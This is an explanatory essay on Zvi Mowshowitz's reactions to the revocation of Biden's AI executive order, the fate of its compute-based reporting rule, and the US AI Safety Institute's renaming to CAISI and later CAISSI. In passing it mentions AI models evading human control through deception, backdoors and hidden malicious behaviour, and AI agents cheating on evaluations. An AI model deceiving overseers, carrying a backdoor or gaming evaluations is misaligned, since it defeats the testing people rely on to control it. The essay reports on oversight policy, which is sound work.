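# Zvi Mowshowitz on the revocation of Biden's AI executive order

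## The Biden order and how it ended

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It was the centrepiece of US federal policy on AI until President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order required companies training the largest AI models to report on that work to the government, and it gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, most with deadlines.

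Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional Magic: The Gathering player, was one of the order's closest readers. He publishes a long numbered post on AI every week in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. The posts have a recurring policy section called "The Quest for Sane Regulations", including in *AI #99*, from the last days of the Biden presidency. Zvi favours lighter regulation almost everywhere except at the frontier of AI. He expects that a race to build machines far more capable than people, and to give them to everyone, would "cause there not to exist, in the physical universe, any humans", as he wrote in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023).

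### Executive orders and rules

An executive order is a directive from the president that the government can enforce as law, as Fortune (2023) explained on the day Biden signed the AI order. It rests on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute, and Congress does not vote on it. The next president holds the same powers and can withdraw the order with a signature. Biden did this on his first day in office in 2021, when he signed an order revoking earlier orders on federal regulation. Trump's list of revocations, printed in the Federal Register (2025), also includes that 2021 order.

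Regulations are harder to undo than executive orders. When an agency turns a president's instruction into a regulation, it normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final text, which rests on a statute. Revoking the order ends the instruction, but a finished regulation stays in force until the agency amends or repeals it, usually through the same procedure. Reports and guidance that agencies have already published also remain, although nobody is under orders to update them.

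### What the Biden order required

Section 4.2 of the order's official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), that works across many contexts and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples in the order include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the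 definition even if its developer added safeguards for its users.

Such a company had to keep the government informed of what training it was doing or planning and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy), how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, the company had to report whatever it had already found out about biological weapons, software exploits, the manipulation of real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require a company to run the tests. Zvi worried that a duty to report results might discourage testing, but then thought it at least as likely to encourage testing, since a company with no tests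 to report would stand out.

Danger is hard to measure in advance, so the order used computation as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) over the whole of training. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data centre linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at this threshold, running at its maximum speed, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum and would take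 longer.

These thresholds were high for 2023. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi quotes in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, pointed out that no company had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations and that, according to one public forecast, the threshold might not affect anyone until after 2025.

Biden needed a statute to make the reports compulsory, so the order invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. Companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the White House that July to share information; the Act, as Fortune noted, made the new duty binding. Another part of section 4.2 drew instead on emergency economic powers, directing the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented their machines for large training runs.

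The order gave the testing and standards work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency inside the Commerce Department. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, including a generative AI companion to its existing AI risk framework, and procedures for red-teaming. It also had to start an initiative on how to evaluate and audit dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Under the order's reporting requirement, companies were eventually to report test results based on NIST's guidance. According to Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, the government created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body inside NIST, in the wake of the order. The order's section on NIST does not name AISI. The Department of Energy had to build tools to check whether models could produce nuclear, chemical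 or biological threats.

Most of the remaining text gives instructions to agencies. Those overseeing critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable, and had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on cybersecurity in banks. Other sections dealt with visas for skilled immigrants, discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI. One section called for a surge in hiring AI specialists, with direct hiring authority and flexible pay. Hiring affects state capacity, a government's practical ability to understand and act on an issue. Zvi wished everyone involved good luck, given what he had heard about federal recruitment and salaries.

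### Zvi's reading in 2023

Zvi spent Halloween reading the whole order, a little under 20,000 words, and published the result as *On the Executive Order*. He wrote that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government." He saw it as a prelude to regulation, with very little regulation in it yet. He was pleased with it, and thought anyone who wanted rules within a few years or worried about extinction should be too. He thought people were better off without it if they wanted the government to leave AI alone for many years and did not fear the most capable models.

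Zvi thought the drafting was mostly competent except for the definition of AI, which he called "terrible". It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". He asked whether that includes a system that generates its own objectives, an image generator such as DALL-E, or an automated toilet flusher. He had GPT-4 write an alternative and rated it above the official one. The drafters took the wording from a chapter of the US Code that, according to the notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, came in with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The definition also mattered less to the reporting requirement, which used the much narrower definition of a dual-use foundation model. Zvi thought that definition was mostly excellent, though he would have softened the minimum size, since a model with 13 billion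 parameters might soon become dangerous.

Zvi's comment on the use of the Defense Production Act was "Sigh", and further down he asked whether presidents could please stop doing that. He never explains the complaint, but others did. The libertarian magazine Reason considered it an abuse to stretch an emergency law to cover a civilian technology, and its *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'* quotes a colleague's view that the Act "has become a license for central planning". The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said that a law typically reserved for war or national emergencies "distorts AI through the lens of security". Zvi objected only to the legal tool. The duty to report seemed eminently reasonable to him, and he called it the biggest thing in the document.

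He also defended the threshold against people on his own side. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where the post also appeared, thought 10^26 was far too high, arguing that reporting puts little burden on a company and lets the government at least track the risks. Zvi answered that a threshold that reached beyond the major labs at first would have provoked a bad reaction and been hard to win support for inside the Biden administration, and that the government could change the number later. His answer is about politics more than danger, and it is plausible given how fierce the reaction was even to the high threshold.

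### Would reporting stay reporting?

Much of that reaction concerned what the reports might turn into. In a statement reproduced in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Ng argued that because computing gets cheaper ("Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch"), a fixed threshold will eventually catch small companies that have no compliance department. He added that governments tend to make reporting requirements more burdensome over time. He wanted the law to regulate applications of AI rather than the training of models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected agencies to gradually convert voluntary guidelines into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime", and thought Congress's inaction would make this easier. Nabeel Qureshi argued that regulations usually start out reasonable and then only tighten, citing the review boards that must approve research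 on human subjects.

Zvi agreed that the slippery-slope argument is usually valid and that regulatory creep is strangling much of civilisation, but he did not expect it here. If the rule remained "tell us what you are doing", the developer of an obviously harmless system over the threshold could report the data centre, the amount of computation and the standard tests it had run, and would then be done. He allowed that the reports might grow into burdens that safety did not require, which he called "a possible world", and said it made sense to watch for this.

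He also drew the opposite conclusion from the pocket-watch argument. Better algorithms and data mean that the same 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year, so a fixed threshold may become too lax, and the government might one day have to lower it. He thought regulating applications could not work once a sufficiently dangerous model was freely available, because people would do whatever it made possible. It would also require monitoring the commands people give to every sufficiently general model, which is far more intrusive than tracking a few enormous computing clusters.

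Commenters on Zvi's newsletter were unconvinced. One told him that the creep he considered merely possible was "a guarantee". Another argued that opponents should ignore the "it's just reports" line and start a huge political fight immediately, while the requirements were still small. The commenter added that people worried about extinction use the same reasoning when they refuse to wait for dangerous AI to arrive before acting. That is a good point, and Zvi's own post supports it. He wrote that costly safety requirements, or outright prohibitions, would eventually have to come, and that "the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point." So the critics were right about where at least this supporter expected regulation to go. They disagreed with him about whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify such measures, which the text of the order could not settle.

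### The revocation

The journalist Matthew Yglesias suggested in 2023 that it was better not to give the administration's work on AI safety much coverage, because attention would lead Republicans to oppose it. A commenter on Zvi's newsletter predicted that Republicans would instead attack the order for not going far enough, and cited an Ipsos poll in which 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects could put the future of humankind at risk. Yglesias's prediction was closer, at least for the party's leaders. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Frazier describes the revocation as fulfilling a campaign promise, in line with a platform that called for faster AI research and deployment.

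Within hours of being sworn in, Trump kept the promise to revoke the order. He did so through Executive Order 14148, published in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a later Trump order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The Biden AI order is item (ggg), between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". AI appears only in the title of the revoked order, so the document contains no argument against the reporting requirement or anything else in the AI policy it ended.

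In support of the revocation, *Trump’s Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the Biden order as a "top-down, one-size-fits-all measure" that threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture, in which big companies bend the rules to their own advantage. This is an odd description of the reporting requirement, which exempted everyone except the developers of the very largest models, but it fits the order's other, sprawling sections better.

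The revocation left some things in place. Section 4 of Trump's order preserved the authority that agencies hold by law, so the Commerce Department kept its statutory powers even though Biden's instruction to it was gone. Section 3 required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. The replacement order three days later called for a similar review of AI actions alone. Biden's January 2025 order on data centres also survived, which Frazier attributed to Trump's wish to see the industry grow. The new export rules on advanced chips survived too, for the time being. *AI #100* (2025), Zvi's first weekly post of the new administration, covered the repeal in a single sentence and noted alongside it that the export rules were still in place.

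## What Zvi thought was lost, and the order that replaced it

That sentence is from the introduction to *AI #100*. Zvi wrote five more sentences about the revocation in the policy section, and they cover most of what he thought was at stake.

Zvi wrote that revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have already done to carry it out. He thought the most important part was the compute threshold that triggered the reporting requirement. Unfortunately, he wrote, several people were now saying that this part would not survive, because agencies had implemented the rest of the order but "somehow" not the threshold. If they were right, the country would need state-level action "that much more", and he would consider the case for letting the federal government handle AI "definitively tested and found incorrect".

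### What Zvi had written in November

Zvi introduces the point about revocation with "As noted previously" but gives no reference. The closest match in his posts from the weeks after the November 2024 election is a passage he quotes in *AI #91* from the policy writer Dean Ball, whose suggestions on AI law he mostly agreed with. Ball thought the Biden order had mostly served to start other federal efforts, so repealing it "on its own does little".

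Zvi was less relaxed about repeal that month. In *AI #89*, just after the election, he wrote that it was unclear how much of the most important parts might survive. A week later, in *AI #90*, he called Trump's handling of the order "a key early test". He thought replacing it with a narrow order that kept the reporting requirement and the core of AISI's work would be a great sign, but matters would look "rather grim" if Trump repealed it without effectively replacing those things.

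He also warned that repeal alone would remove the wrong things. Conservatives complained most about NIST's AI risk framework, a voluntary document that Ball considered comically overbroad and that some states were starting to write into law. Revoking the order would leave the framework in place but end the reporting requirement, which Zvi wanted to keep and which depended on the order alone.

Ball also wanted to keep the reporting requirement, and proposed a new order that would preserve its substance with a threshold that rose over time. He opposed nearly every proposal that went further than transparency, so his support is good evidence that one could favor the requirement without sharing Zvi's fear of extinction. Zvi agreed with him that policy should start with transparency and state capacity, so that the government could act later if it had to. Zvi counted only two serious American attempts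 at such transparency: the reporting requirement and SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models that the governor vetoed. What happened to the requirement would therefore be "a major update" for him. He would have a lot of hope if Trump effectively preserved it, and if not, "it's pretty terrible".

### What became of the reporting rule

Zvi was right that most of the agencies' work outlived the order. The law firm Mintz (2025) counted over 60 studies, reports, guidance documents and councils that already existed, so it considered the repeal partly symbolic. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded".

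Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that had campaigned for AISI, published a more careful inventory, *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* It sorts what the order created into standalone projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations. Finished projects, such as NIST's generative AI companion to its risk framework, would probably survive. The rest was more vulnerable. For example, a pilot scheme giving researchers access to computing power could probably continue until January 2026 but might take no new projects.

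The regulations were the weakest of all, because they did not exist yet. Section 4.2 of the Biden order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies. A president can order an agency to write a report, but these companies had no duty to report until the department acted. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed regulation in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 (linked by the law firm Proskauer), more than ten months after Biden signed the order. The bureau asked for public comments, but the Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule.

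On 20 January Trump also imposed a general regulatory freeze, as new presidents usually do. It stopped agencies from proposing or finalising rules until his appointees had reviewed them, which paused the draft reporting rule. It also paused the rule on cloud providers and their foreign customers, which the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 but not finalised. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the reporting rule was unlikely to survive in its current form, since some Republicans in Congress considered it a flawed use of the Defense Production Act.

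So the people Zvi had been reading were correct, and his "somehow" has an ordinary explanation. Binding duties on private companies have to go through rulemaking, which is slow, and the department had not finished when the presidency changed hands. Implemented rules do survive a revocation, but this one had not been implemented.

It is harder to establish what companies had reported by January 2025. Shortly after the election, Axios wrote that many of the order's instructions and reporting requirements were "well underway", which would make a repeal largely moot. A few weeks later, Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) named the reporting requirements and the standards for what the government buys as the two places where Trump could make a real difference. Both accounts may be right. The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information from particular companies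 without a general regulation, so some reports may have come in that way before the revocation ended the instruction to keep asking for them.

The voluntary commitments that sixteen AI companies had made to the Biden White House on independent security testing and information sharing also remained. The companies could choose whether to keep them.

### One training run, before and after

Suppose a company owns a cluster with twice the computing power of the Biden order's reporting threshold for clusters. It trains a model using four times the order's threshold number of operations for training, and runs the machines at a plausible 40% of their theoretical maximum. The run takes about 58 days. If it starts on 1 December 2024, it passes the training threshold in mid-December and finishes on 28 January, eight days after the revocation.

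Under the order, this company should have told the government about its cluster's existence, location and power before the training run began, along with its plan for the run and how it was protecting the run from attackers. Later it should have reported who held the model's weights and what its red-team tests had found. But because there was no final regulation, the company was legally required to report any of this only if the Commerce Department had sent it an individual demand.

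On 21 January the training run is still going and the model is better than it was in December, but the order no longer requires anyone to ask about it. The tests of the finished model, the most useful item on the list, are due in February, and the company can keep the results to itself. The company saves some paperwork, which costs very little compared with the run.

### The case for revocation

Supporters of the revocation rarely talked about that paperwork. The Republican platform, quoted in WMAL's *Trump expected to trash Biden’s AI agenda*, said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Blaze Media's *Trump’s AI vision* objected to a 63-page plan to regulate and control AI, with sections on equity, climate change and "hypothetical existential risks". The think tank Brookings, which did not campaign for repeal, also described the order as regulation-heavy.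 Axios, by contrast, thought the order largely did not aim to regulate the private sector, which was closer to the facts for the period up to January 2025.

Zvi had already answered the complaint about overreach. When Ball called the order an "everything bagel" of liberal causes, Zvi replied in *AI #90* that this was dramatically different from the order he had read, which was mostly about reporting by major labs and making government more competent. He conceded that the risk framework included "a bunch of stuff that shouldn't be there", and he advised the new administration to keep the transparency and the state capacity and throw out whatever else it disliked. On that view, overreach was a reason to cut the order down, which Trump could have done instead of revoking it. The objection to using the Defense Production Act does apply to the reporting requirement itself, but someone who holds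 it could still want Congress to pass a proper statute.

Another concern was the burden on developers, especially small ones. According to Axios (2025), smaller AI companies, represented by the venture capital firm a16z, felt that they had not pushed their agenda hard enough when Biden wrote his order. A commenter on *AI #89* quoted Vice President JD Vance telling a Senate hearing that rules made "under duress from the current incumbents" would work to the incumbents' advantage. That is a reasonable worry about licensing, but it fits the reporting requirement badly, because at this threshold the incumbents were the ones who had to report.

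The argument from competition is the most serious. Pirate Wires' *3 Priorities for Dismantling Biden's Anti-AI Regime* (2025), published the day after the revocation, argued for unleashing the best Americans "instead of slowing them down" and treated the repeal as only the start of undoing Biden's damage. Others argued that staying ahead of China matters more than safety. Zvi compared this to a monkey that has to get the banana before the other monkey does and so sees no reason to avoid poisoning it. He wrote of staying ahead and safety, "It is not easy, you must do both."

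A report to the Commerce Department would not have slowed the training run in the example. The best reply from supporters of the revocation is that reports come first and restrictions later, which Zvi had more or less admitted in 2023. So the disagreement is about whether the "hypothetical existential risks" are real. Someone who thinks they are imaginary has no use for the reports and good reason to fear the restrictions that follow, while those who take the risks seriously will find it strange that the government does not even want to know who is training which models.

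### Had the federal government been tested?

Zvi's conclusion about the states goes back to the fight over SB 1047, when opponents of the bill argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. In *AI #90* he noted that OpenAI, after the election, was asking the new administration for power lines, nuclear plants and chip factories. If OpenAI had seriously opposed the bill because it wasn't federal, he asked, why did it now say nothing about federal action on safety, or about the danger that Trump would undo the action already taken?

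The complaint is fair, but "definitively" is too strong. The policy that failed was an executive order, and people who wanted federal rules could answer that they had meant a statute. But Congress had not passed one, and Zvi, who expected very capable AI soon, did not think there was much time to wait.

Zvi did not want just any state law. He and Ball both thought a bill then pending in Texas, which regulated how people use AI, was awful. Zvi thought the defeat of SB 1047 had left a gap that such bills would fill, and losing the federal requirement could only widen it.

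### The replacement order

The Biden order had no successor for three days. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen the AI work they had begun under it. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which is short and contains no compute threshold or reporting requirement.

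The order's policy sentence, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), commits the United States to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance". The stated purposes are national security, economic competitiveness and "human flourishing". The rest of the order uses this policy as the standard for judging Biden's policies and writing new ones.

The order next requires a review of everything agencies did under the Biden order. Trump gave the job to his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. Agencies are to suspend, revise or withdraw anything the advisers find that stands in the way of the policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected career staff to stop new work in the meantime and to resume a programme only when the new administration had reaffirmed it, which would hurt an unfinished rule's chances. Someone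 in the administration could defend the reporting requirement under the new policy by arguing that national security is easier to protect when the government knows what the labs are training, but they would have to be willing to make that case.

Trump's order singled out one set of Biden policies by name, the White House budget office's guidance on how federal agencies use AI, and gave the office 60 days, until 24 March, to revise it. The guidance restricted uses that affect people's rights or safety. It covered the government's own conduct, so it did not affect what developers must report.

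Finally, the order gave the same three advisers 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to submit an action plan for achieving the policy. In *AI #101*, Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying, "The plan is to make a plan." Gastfriend called the order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

The review did not cover Biden's rule on exporting advanced chips, which the Commerce Department had issued in January under separate export-control powers. *AI #99* had described the rule as an attempt to actually stop China from getting the computing power it needs, and it also restricted sales to most other countries. It intervened in the market much more heavily than the reporting requirement did, and at this point it had not been revoked.

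### "Human flourishing"

Zvi read the policy sentence in two ways. Its emphasis on dominance, competitiveness and national security could mean "full speed ahead", with no room to consider safety, which he said is not how one preserves national security. But he called "human flourishing" a shibboleth, a phrase that people on the same side use to recognise each other. To him it meant that the future still has value for us, which requires people not to die, probably requires them to stay in control, and "definitely requires things like safety and alignment". He counted it as a positive sign among many negative ones.

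This is a generous reading, and Zvi had not made it two months earlier. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised AI development rooted in "Free Speech and Human Flourishing". In *AI #90* he preferred the phrase to "democratic values" but called it mostly a "semantic stopsign", words that end a question without answering it, and thought that by default it probably meant acceleration. The replacement order doesn't define the phrase. Fortune linked the wording to the campaign, which seems the more likely source. The administration may still have meant something by it, but the missing reporting requirement is better evidence of what it wanted.

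When asked on 25 January whether he worried about artificial superintelligence, Trump said that there are always risks, compared the danger to a "rabbit that gets away" and promised not to let it happen. Zvi also found this hopeful. He called it excellent news, reading it as a very Trumpian way of saying that things could go horribly wrong and that the government should prevent it. But he thought that Trump was, for the moment, in thrall to people whose only priority was to beat China.

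Zvi's test was whether officials would act as if they cared enough about human flourishing to put it first, and whether they understood what that would take. "We will find out", he wrote. He already saw many reasons for scepticism, and the panic days after Trump signed the order over a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had not improved the outlook.

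## The AI Safety Institute after the revocation

AISI stayed open after the revocation and could rely on NIST's own authority to work on testing and standards. But Congress had passed no law establishing AISI or setting out its duties, so a new Commerce Secretary could rename it, redirect it or let it decline.

AISI mainly tested AI models. In 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff examine new models before the public could use them. Evaluators give a model tasks that would be dangerous if it did them well, such as breaking into a computer system, and see how far it gets. The developer learns about problems before release, and the government learns early what new models can do. AISI also wrote guidance for companies on running their own tests.

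Some tests are hard to run outside government. To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons would help someone build one, the tester has to know the right answer, which is classified. In November 2024 AISI launched the TRAINS Taskforce to bring together national security and AI expertise from across the government. NIST (2024) expected more agencies to join over time.

### February 2025

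AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after the revocation. A few days later, Vice President Vance led the American delegation, which included no AISI staff, to an international AI summit in Paris. In the week of 17 February, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 posts by dismissing its probationary employees, as other agencies were already doing.

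Probation is a trial period at the start of a federal job, usually one year and sometimes two, when an employee is much easier to dismiss. Recently promoted employees can be on probation too. An old laboratory has few probationary employees at any time, but AISI had done nearly all its hiring since the start of 2024, so many of its staff were still on probation or only just past it. A rule targeting probationary employees would therefore affect AISI much more than the rest of NIST, even if the rule had nothing to do with AI.

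It is unclear how many AISI employees were dismissed. The figure of 497 comes from a reported plan for dismissals across all of NIST, not just AISI. But the institute was not gutted. In mid-2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described it as still testing frontier models "as it has always done", with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend.

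### "American State Capacity on the Brink"

Zvi didn't know any of this when he published *AI #104: American State Capacity on the Brink* on 20 February. He opened the post with the firings. He wrote that AISI was the government's primary source of many forms of state capacity on AI, and "the only way we can have insight into what is happening" or run safety tests that involve classified information. Losing it would be a "massive own goal".

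Zvi also argued from the administration's own priorities. The administration had made it clear that it would not give up a little AI capability to get a lot of safety. Zvi disagreed with that position but could understand it up to a point. Firing AISI's staff, however, would not increase AI capability. He described AISI's work as "a pure win", saying that it helped companies run better voluntary tests, let the government understand what they were building, and helped the government use AI itself.

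He made the same argument about other staff. NIST also houses the programme that subsidises American chip factories, so the cuts would weaken the semiconductor industry that the administration wanted to rebuild. At the Food and Drug Administration, firing the people who approve medical devices that use AI makes approval harder to get, while the devices still need it. Zvi thought the people behind the firings disliked the idea of the government having employees, whatever their work, and were not targeting AI safety in particular.

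"The only way" is an exaggeration, because the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies also had people who understood both computers and classified weapons information, and some of them worked with AISI. But the leading developers had agreed to bring their models to AISI, and another agency would have had to negotiate that access again. Zvi drew his "red line" at preserving AISI, even under different leadership. He saw decisions short of that line as trade-offs he strongly disagreed with, and described crossing it as "some people just want to watch the world burn".

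Mowshowitz asked readers to do what they could to stop the firings, and thought people who were not typical AI safety advocates could be especially useful if they raised the matter on Twitter. Commenters on LessWrong were unsure this was wise. One had called members of Congress but worried that publicity would attract the people who wanted everyone fired. The commenter passed on a message from someone at AISI, who said that the relevant people were already talking to each other and that it was better to do this "in a carefully controlled manner". According to another message, attention from people associated with effective altruism or extinction risk could make AISI "stick out as a safety thing that should be killed". The commenter was reluctant to trust that somebody behind the scenes was handling it, but thought the danger was real.

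Zvi had partly anticipated this objection by appealing to people outside the usual circle, but a newsletter about AI risk was always going to reach mostly people inside it. Nobody can say whether the public pleas helped, hurt or made no difference. The commenters were at least right about the politics of the word "safety", which was dropped from AISI's name less than four months later.

### AISI becomes CAISI

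Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao's *From Safety to Secure Innovation* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and his promise that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao found the language somewhat contradictory because the new centre was also supposed to uphold national security standards.

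The new mission was less dramatic than the statement. CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept the voluntary agreements, testing and work on guidelines. Its evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and it would look for malign foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries. The centre also has the diplomatic task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that carries the name the centre took in 2026.

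The list does not mention AI systems escaping human control, the risk Zvi cares about most and one the Biden order had included in its definition of a dangerous model. The words "such as" allow for including it, but "demonstrable" makes it easy to leave out, because by the time anyone can demonstrate a loss of control, it may be too late to do much about it.

The British government had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. In *AI #104*, Zvi worried that people would change the work to fit the new name, since it is easy to decide that "security" does not cover the largest dangers. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had explained that "security" still included loss of control.

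He was no more certain about the American change. In *AI #119*, published two days after Lutnick's announcement, he asked whether it was the end of AISI and a disaster or "a tactical renaming to calm certain people down". He thought it might turn the institute into an opponent of any attempt to make AI secure, or might be a meaningless gesture to placate critics such as Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI. He found that most of the announcement was worded as pro-innovation but that "the underlying actions are remarkably similar".

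His main objection was that the search for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour covered only adversaries' systems. American models can have security flaws too, and an American company could put in a backdoor. Zvi thought that keeping standards voluntary for American companies was no reason to leave out their models, because CAISI could test them after release, as it planned to test Chinese ones, without requiring anything of their developers. He acknowledged that Lutnick might agree and have chosen the wording for how it sounded. NIST's list in late 2026 still confines that search to adversaries' systems, though another item covers the capabilities of American systems as well.

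Others were more certain. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" as a sign of bipartisan support. The group supported AISI, so it had good reason to describe the change in a way that held the administration to that mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, instead saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

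Evidence supports both readings. In March 2026 NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. From that list alone, a reader would not guess that the centre began as a safety institute. But its staff were still testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and they published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a topic close to the old institute's concerns.

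### New agreements and a halt to publishing

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's habit of putting rapid innovation first. The agreements also continued AISI's work. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*, they included tests before release and expanded on the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which CAISI had updated to match Lutnick's directives. CAISI now had voluntary agreements with five leading developers, up from two under AISI. Later that month, Transformer reported, the department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

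CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems that federal agencies might buy. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also given NIST, including CAISI, a part in preparing for AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) sets out the problem for that work, which involves adding AI to the standards and procedures that organisations follow when something goes wrong.

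Its leadership was less steady. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. According to Transformer, the White House had Burns removed after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

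Between those two departures, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June. A week earlier, Trump had signed an order on AI security that gave the classified testing of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Zvi summarized the news in *AI #172*, under the heading "Super Secret Evals", as "US government tells CAISI to stop publishing evals. Oh no."

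There is a case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer systems helps attackers choose which model to use. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted that the security agencies had a role, but he wanted CAISI's research published wherever possible. In a letter to two White House officials, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers. He added that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how its models compared with American ones and helped businesses avoid unsafe software. Zvi had argued in February 2025 that the centre's work serves American competitiveness as well as safety, and now a senator from the president's own party was making a similar argument.

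The halt was partial. NIST's website has a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. CAISI had earlier published assessments of models from DeepSeek, also a Chinese company, in September 2025 and May 2026. In *AI #119*, Zvi complained that the government would look for hidden flaws only in foreign models. CAISI does test American models, but the public sees little of what it finds.

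Transformer judged that CAISI had been sidelined, though it was not under threat. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI appears to have tested the model days beforehand, and Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities. The decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests seem to have had little influence on it. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

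Transformer also compared CAISI with its British counterpart, which has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that were not listed, but this is still a poor result for the country where the companies are based. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, a third of it from a temporary loan. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million and write its existing duties into law, which was never done for AISI.

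### CAISSI and the White House

By October 2026 the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST now uses it in place of "AI" in CAISSI's task list.

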